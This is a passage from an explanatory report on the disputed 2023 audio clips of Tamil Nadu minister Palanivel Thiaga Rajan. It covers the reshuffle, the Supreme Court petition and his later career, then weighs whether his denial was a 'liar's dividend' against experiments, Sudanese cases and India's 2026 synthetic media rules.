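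The broader explanation fits the rest of the reshuffle well. Frontline reported that the DMK had decided to bring in at least two new ministers before the assembly's budget session began, which was before the clips appeared. Discontent over money also helps explain why Thiaga Rajan had few allies in the cabinet. It explains the timing less well, because his colleagues had complained for months while Stalin kept him in finance.

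The clips explain the timing better. The Week's DMK sources said that Stalin had been planning a major reshuffle while the assembly was sitting, but had not intended to change the finance or industries portfolios. If they were right, the clips probably put Thiaga Rajan's job at risk. But both clips had been public for a week when, according to Frontline, the leadership decided against moving him. Some further pressure or calculation must have changed Stalin's mind by 11 May, but there is little evidence of what it was apart from South First's unnamed sources. The clips most likely gave Thiaga Rajan's existing critics an opportunity, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

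The timing of the reshuffle does not show that the clips were genuine, because Thiaga Rajan could also have lost the finance ministry over a convincing fake if enough colleagues believed it. Frontline reported that most party members were convinced the voice was his and regarded criticism of the first family as "the ultimate sacrilege". Some of them would have known how he talked in private, so their opinion has some value, but the magazine did not say what they based it on. A DMK source who had worked with both men later told ThePrint that Udhayanidhi had thought highly of Thiaga Rajan until the clips appeared and then lost trust in him. That loss of trust would be a strong political reason to move him, whether or not it was justified.

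Frontline also wrote that the DMK leadership now knew how the episode had unfolded and which people and firms were involved, but it named none of them. It referred to a "surreptitious recording" of the minister's outbursts, which implies that the speech was real, though it also noted his denial.

### The petition

Pranesh Rajamanickam, a voter from Tamil Nadu, asked the Supreme Court to order an inquiry by a panel led by one of its former judges. He filed the case as public interest litigation, which allows a citizen to sue on the public's behalf, under Article 32 of the constitution, which lets people go straight to the Supreme Court over violations of their fundamental rights. Reports differ on what the inquiry would examine. Sharma (2023), in *'Bogus Petition'*, described a judicial probe into the clips, while Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court junks "bogus petition" for inquiry against TN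 Minister* described an inquiry into the financial impropriety alleged in them.

Rajamanickam argued the case himself. According to India Legal, he said Thiaga Rajan had lost the finance ministry because of the clips, and asked why Stalin would have moved him if the voice was not his. He also said he was entitled, as a citizen, to know the reasons for the decision. His argument about the voice assumes that only a genuine recording could have led Stalin to move the minister.

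On 7 August 2023 Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud and Justices J. B. Pardiwala and Manoj Misra dismissed what they called "an absolutely bogus petition". According to Telangana Today's *SC trashes PIL seeking probe into audio clips of TN Minister* (2023), they said that a clip in which the former finance minister allegedly referred to the chief minister's family had "no evidentiary value" and was "hearsay at best". They said that a petitioner needed actionable evidence and should not misuse Article 32 or turn the court into a political forum, and that Rajamanickam had "sufficient remedy under the criminal law". They also said that they could not inquire into political decisions about ministers' portfolios.

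Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. The remarks about other people's money are hearsay even if the voice is Thiaga Rajan's. A senior DMK functionary had made much the same point to Frontline in May, saying that even if the tapes were true, a junior minister did not know enough for his remarks to be more than hearsay. The objection is weaker on the question of who was speaking, because a recording with a reliable history could be direct evidence that a person said the words on it.

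The court called the petition "bogus" and refused Rajamanickam's request to have the Central Forensic Science Laboratory, a national government laboratory, examine the recordings. It did not rule on whether the clips were authentic, so the dismissal supports neither Thiaga Rajan's claim that they were fabricated nor his opponents' claim that they are real. The court did order a forensic examination in the later Manipur case.

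### Thiaga Rajan's later career

Thiaga Rajan stayed in the cabinet and spoke out less. ThePrint's *Once embroiled in audiotape row, PTR has patched up with Stalin* cites DMK sources who dated his reconciliation with Stalin to January 2024. One of them said the friction ended when Stalin appointed Thiaga Rajan's mother to chair the Meenakshi Amman temple.

In August 2024, South First's *Reshuffle of Tamil Nadu Cabinet may bring back Palanivel Thiaga Rajan* reported that he might return to the finance ministry, but he never did. A source at DMK headquarters had told ThePrint that giving him the ministry back could lead people to assume his alleged remarks on the tape were true. The source also mentioned his poor relations with the finance secretary. In May 2023, ministers had warned that punishing him would have the same effect. If people could take either his removal or his return as confirmation,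 his cabinet position is weak evidence of whether the clips are real.

He publicly expressed frustration with his new post in April 2025. Replying in the assembly to a request for a technology park, he said that his department received very little money and controlled only a fraction of the state's technology parks, an arrangement he said went back more than two decades. He said that only those with "the finances, talent and power" could help, and added, "We don't have that." The Statesman's *TN minister laments lack of adequate funds for his IT department* reported that the Speaker told him to raise such matters with the chief minister instead. His complaint supports the view that the 2023 move was a demotion, whatever Stalin's reason for it.

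Thiaga Rajan held the technology post until the DMK lost power in May 2026. In the same election he lost Madurai Central, which he had held since 2016, to Madhar Badhurudeen of Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam. That party's leader, the film star Vijay, became chief minister. The Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026) gives Badhurudeen 63,414 votes (42.68%) and Thiaga Rajan 44,286 (29.8%). ThePrint's *PTR faces Vijay tsunami* (2026) puts Thiaga Rajan's 2021 share at 49.47% and still calls the tapes "unverified".

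There is no good reason to blame the clips for Thiaga Rajan's defeat, which came three years later, in the year the whole government fell. He attributed the defeat to a mood against incumbents in a four-page note covered by The News Minute (2026). Neither that report nor South First's *DMK leader Dr P Thiaga Rajan announces break from public life* (2026) mentions any comment from him on the recordings. He said he would take a few weeks away from public life and work on a book.

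His opponents were still raising the subject in September 2025, when Palaniswami told a campaign crowd that Stalin still refused to comment on the clips, according to *2 yrs on, CM yet to comment on PTR audio clip row* (The New Indian Express, 2025). Stalin had in fact commented on 2 May 2023, though he said little. In August 2026 Annamalai said in a speech that he had audio evidence of ministers in the new TVK government taking bribes. DT Next's report of the speech does not mention the 2023 recordings.

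General news searches found no later statement from Thiaga Rajan or Shankar about the clips, no sign that Annamalai had given his hour-long tape to a court, and no inquiry under the new government. They could have missed a police complaint or a lower-court filing.

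## Whether the denial was a case of the liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. *Deep Fakes* (2018) surveys the harm that convincing forgeries could do to individuals and public life. It argues that even when nothing has been forged, public awareness of deepfakes makes it "easier for liars to avoid accountability for things that are in fact true". Warnings about deepfakes could make this worse, since people are more likely to believe a denial if they have heard how easily software can copy a voice.

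Rest of World suggested in 2023 that the Thiaga Rajan affair "could be the first high-profile case" of the liar's dividend in India. It defined the term as "the ability of the powerful to claim plausible deniability of unflattering footage". This is looser than Chesney and Citron's original definition, which requires a lie, because it would also cover a minister who truthfully called a recording fake.

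### How the case reached Washington

Some later accounts left out the words "could be". One Young World's profile of the reporter, Nilesh Christopher, says that his investigation revealed "a growing phenomenon" called the liar's dividend, and that US Senate testimony cited his reporting.

Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. His written statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites the article four times, only in footnotes, and never names Thiaga Rajan. One footnote supports a list of harms that includes using claims of AI generation to dismiss verifiable content. Another supports a passage on how hard it is to arrange fast, high-quality forensic analysis. The statement comes closest to calling the case an example of the liar's dividend where Gregory says that the public's use of detection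 tools has increased doubt about real footage and enabled the liar's dividend.

Two months later, in *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), Gregory told a House subcommittee that people were using claims of AI generation to dismiss real content "from human rights defenders and journalists". His only source for that claim was the same article. The claim fits the article's example from Myanmar, where the army had challenged real evidence of abuses, much better than it fits Tamil Nadu, where a rival politician promoted both clips and the forensic teams disagreed about one of them. WITNESS had arranged the forensic tests, so its citations are not an independent judgement on the case.

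Rijul Gupta, whose company DeepMedia had tested the clips, raised the general problem at another Senate hearing in April 2024. According to Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, he said that the bigger threat was "what the fake content does to the real content", because anyone could now call a recording a deepfake. Gupta sells deepfake detection, so he had a commercial interest in the warning.

### Testing the label against the record

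The denial was a case of the liar's dividend, in the term's original sense, only if four things are true. The recording must be genuine. The speaker must know it is genuine and deny it anyway. The existence of AI fakes must make the denial more believable, and the speaker must gain from it.

Based on the forensic evidence, the second clip probably meets the requirement that the recording be genuine, at least for the voice, though its cuts may misrepresent the conversation. The forensic teams disagreed about the first clip, so whether it meets the requirement remains open.

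No voice test can show what Thiaga Rajan knew. He denied both clips, the second more firmly. A person who had complained at length about the chief minister's family would probably remember doing so. But if someone had rearranged his words, he could sincerely have believed he never said what was in the clip. He might also have failed to recognise a short extract. The evidence that he knowingly denied a genuine recording is therefore weaker than the evidence that the voice is his.

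It is harder still to say whether AI made the denial more believable. Thiaga Rajan clearly tried to use the existence of AI fakes to support it, citing cloned singers and altered videos. The timing may have helped him, because false denials succeed more easily when people expect more fakes than there are. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. The fact-checkers and journalists had expected deceptive deepfakes to be the main misuse of AI in politics, but saw relatively few. Christopher told them that political AI had ended up being used for voter outreach and memes.

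However, politicians disowned recordings before voice cloning was widely available. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called tapes of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. No poll measured how many people in Tamil Nadu believed Thiaga Rajan, or why. Frontline reported that most DMK members thought the voice was his, which suggests that the AI argument did little to persuade them.

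Thiaga Rajan won a cautious public endorsement from Stalin and kept a seat in the cabinet, but he lost the finance ministry less than three weeks after his first denial. He may still have gained from denying the remarks, if admitting them or saying nothing would have left him worse off. An admission would probably have ended his time in the cabinet, so he plausibly gained something by denying the second clip. This does not show that mentioning AI helped him, because a plain "I never said this" might have given Stalin the same cover for keeping him.

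Thiaga Rajan's denial of the second clip is a reasonable candidate for an attempted liar's dividend, though it is uncertain whether the denial helped him. The case is weaker for the first clip because a liar's dividend requires an authentic recording, and that clip's authenticity is in doubt.

### If the first clip was fake

If Reality Defender was right about the first clip, somebody forged Thiaga Rajan's voice while he was finance minister, an opposition leader promoted the forgery, and national media spread a figure of 30,000 crore rupees that he never mentioned. He told the truth about it, and many people, including colleagues, did not believe him. He could not produce an original recording, because a fully synthetic clip has none. The advice to distrust audio without an attributable source, which looks evasive if the clip was real, would have been correct. Calling his denial a case of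 the liar's dividend would wrongly accuse him of lying, after the forgery had already harmed him.

Experiments support the idea that such a forgery can do lasting damage. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed the politician's reputation, whether or not they were made with AI, but text-only fakes did not. Journalistic fact checks reduced the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which altered videos hurt politicians even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Neither result comes from audio alone, but both suggest that a true denial may not repair the damage.

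The second clip, if genuine, weakens this reading. It would show that the speaker had complained privately about the same two men and that somebody had a real recording. A person with real material has little need to forge more. But Shankar posted the first clip and Annamalai released the second, and no published evidence shows that both came from the same tape. A forger who knew of the minister's private views could have written a plausible script.

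Both readings could also be partly right, if Thiaga Rajan was the victim of a fake on 19 April and then denied a genuine recording on 26 April. Whichever version is correct, the available evidence does not establish that he lied, because it does not show what he knew or what the uncut conversation contained.

### Experiments on false claims of fakery

The best evidence on whether the tactic works comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals, two involving Democrats and two involving Republicans, in which a former politician had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants read about the remarks, and in two of the experiments others watched a video of them.

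The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response. In four of the experiments, one group saw no response, another saw a rebuttal stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more, and a third saw one that blamed political opponents. The researchers called these two rebuttals "informational uncertainty" and "oppositional rallying". The politicians had not made these statements, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

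The table shows how much each rebuttal changed that index, compared with silence, in the two experiments that included video. Effects are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In this kind of research, an effect of 0.1 counts as small and 0.2 as medium.

| Rebuttal | Scandal shown as | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Text | +0.19 | +0.24 |
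| Uncertainty | Video | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Rallying | Text | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Rallying | Video | no significant effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. A false claim of misinformation cut that to between 32% and 34%. The rallying message had the largest effect on the politician's own side (0.28), but it also affected supporters of the other party (0.17).

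Why such a rebuttal works is less clear. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no rebuttal believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that saw one. Three of the earlier experiments found no significant effect on belief, possibly because their question was vaguer.

In a separate experiment, support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. It was 0.06 higher than after a plain denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If that holds elsewhere, politicians who blame deepfakes, as Thiaga Rajan did, may benefit mostly from denying the charge at all.

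Schiff and colleagues did not test audio alone, and named it as a question for later research. Audio could work like either video or text. Like video, it lets people hear the remarks for themselves, but they can't see who is speaking. Many people in India also came across the first clip as a number in a headline, which is closer to the text condition. Thiaga Rajan used both strategies, uncertainty when he talked about what technology could do and rallying when he blamed a "blackmail gang".

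These numbers may not apply directly to Thiaga Rajan's case. The American participants judged inactive politicians over offensive remarks, and read the rebuttal straight after the scandal. Thiaga Rajan was in office, took three days to answer the first clip, and depended more on one party leader than on voters. In the experiment that tested a fact check, the check also seemed to eliminate the gain, though the gain was only 0.08 without it. Rest of World did not publish its tests until July 2023, two months after Stalin had moved Thiaga Rajan.

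The weak results for video may not last either. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) concluded from a later experiment that people may succeed in discrediting genuine audiovisual evidence by calling it fake. As voice and video tools improve, the claim that a recording was made with them becomes easier to believe.

### A denial that met distrust in Sudan

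A Sudanese case resembles the Tamil Nadu case more closely than the American experiments do, because it involved leaked audio and a politician who blamed AI. In July 2023, Mubarak Ardol posted a joint statement with another politician about a recording of the two sharing unpopular views on Sudan's 2018 revolution. He said that rivals had generated it with AI from publicly available samples of their voices. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed 2025) reports that public investigations showed the recording was authentic.

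Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust, 1.9% expressed trust and 2.9% were uncertain. The most common type of reason, making up 35.2% of those recorded, was disbelief that AI could have made the recording. Commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, much as Reality Defender pointed to the broken sentences and filler words in Thiaga Rajan's second clip. Others had a low opinion of Ardol. One told him that if he were somebody important, they might have believed his enemies would fake his voice.

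For comparison, Mohamed examined 106 comments on a post sharing a cloned recording of Sudan's army chief. Of these, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust, but only 10.3% of the reasons given concerned AI. Most commenters seemed to be judging the politics or the person who posted the recording.

The study shows that blaming AI can fail badly in public. It cannot show whether Ardol would have done better by staying silent, and people who write popular comments are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion. "Distrust" also covered doubts about the post as a whole, not only about the AI claim.

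In another Sudanese case, by contrast, supporters of the army claimed that the rival commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead and that footage of him alive was fake. In a survey that Mohamed cites, 47.4% of the 378 people who had later seen a video of him disbelieved it or were unsure. People seem to accept claims of fakery when they already want to believe them. If that holds in Tamil Nadu, Thiaga Rajan's admirers would believe his claim that the clips were fabricated and BJP supporters would not, whatever the forensic teams said.

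### Two later disputes in India

In November 2024, on the eve of the state election in Maharashtra, the BJP shared recordings said to be of two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, discussing the use of bitcoin to fund the campaign. Both denied that the voices were theirs. Fact-checkers ran the clips through detection software, which indicated that most were synthetic. Thiaga Rajan had outside support of this kind only for his first clip, and only from one team. Detectors make mistakes, and the results left the remaining clips unsettled. Even so, the assumption that a politician who blames AI must be lying would probably have been wrong for most of these recordings.

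The other dispute involved Thiaga Rajan's own party, the DMK. In April 2026, about 20 days before Tamil Nadu voted, the YouTuber Maridhas Malaichamy released audio in which a voice said to be that of DMK member of parliament A. Raja called Stalin unfit to lead. South First's *Criticism of Stalin, 2G scam remarks* (2026) reports that Raja sent a legal notice the next day, alleging that someone had edited parts of a conversation together out of context and raising the possibility of AI. Maridhas replied that the audio was authentic, complained that the notice didn't identify any false passage, and refused to reveal his source. South First reported no forensic test. The dispute resembles the one over Thiaga Rajan's clips before Rest of World had them examined, because in both cases the source was anonymous and the allegation of tampering was unspecific.

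### What India's synthetic media rules reach

India's first rules on synthetic media came into force on 20 February 2026. They cover audio and visual material, and mostly bind the platforms that host it or offer tools for making it. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- AI-generated material must carry a label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier.
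- Large social media platforms must use automated tools or other measures to check what users declare about their uploads.
- Platforms must act on takedown orders within three hours, or two for intimate imagery.

The government justifies the rules by pointing to harm that fakes have already done. DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* summarises this harm as fabricated videos that influenced elections, fraudulent audio used in financial crime, and synthetic images that damaged reputations. If the first clip was forged, Thiaga Rajan suffered the kind of harm that the rules address, and a fast takedown might have limited it.

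The rules are much less useful to someone trying to check a denial, since a forger can ignore them. The identifier points to the platform's computer system but doesn't record how someone made or edited the file, so it would not reveal cuts like those in the second clip. WITNESS also notes that the rules don't require a cryptographic signature or any other way to confirm that the metadata is unaltered.

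Automated checking might even strengthen a false denial. If a detector wrongly labelled a genuine leak as AI-generated, the politician could cite the result as apparently neutral evidence. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025) asked the government to withdraw the checking requirement because "AI detection is not an exact science", but the government kept it. Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* describes how detection results were used to discredit a real photograph of a protest in Tehran that had been edited with AI.

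WITNESS fears that the short deadlines will encourage platforms to remove material first and review it later, with no notice to the user and no appeal. It calls this a route to the liar's dividend during elections and protests. The rules also allow a platform to give a complainant the identity of a user who broke them, which could deter people from posting genuine leaks. WITNESS offers no Indian case in which these predictions have come true. It also credits the government with improvements to the draft, including exemptions for routine work such as noise reduction and the removal of a requirement that visible labels cover 10% of the content.

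WITNESS would prefer an open standard that records each step in a file's history, and it belongs to the coalition that develops the leading one. Such a record could help a politician prove that a clip was altered, or a journalist prove that it was not. But Gregory told the Senate that including this record should be optional for material made without AI, partly to protect people who need anonymity, and that nobody should treat a missing record as a sign that the material is fake. Someone who secretly tapes a minister has a strong reason to leave the record out.
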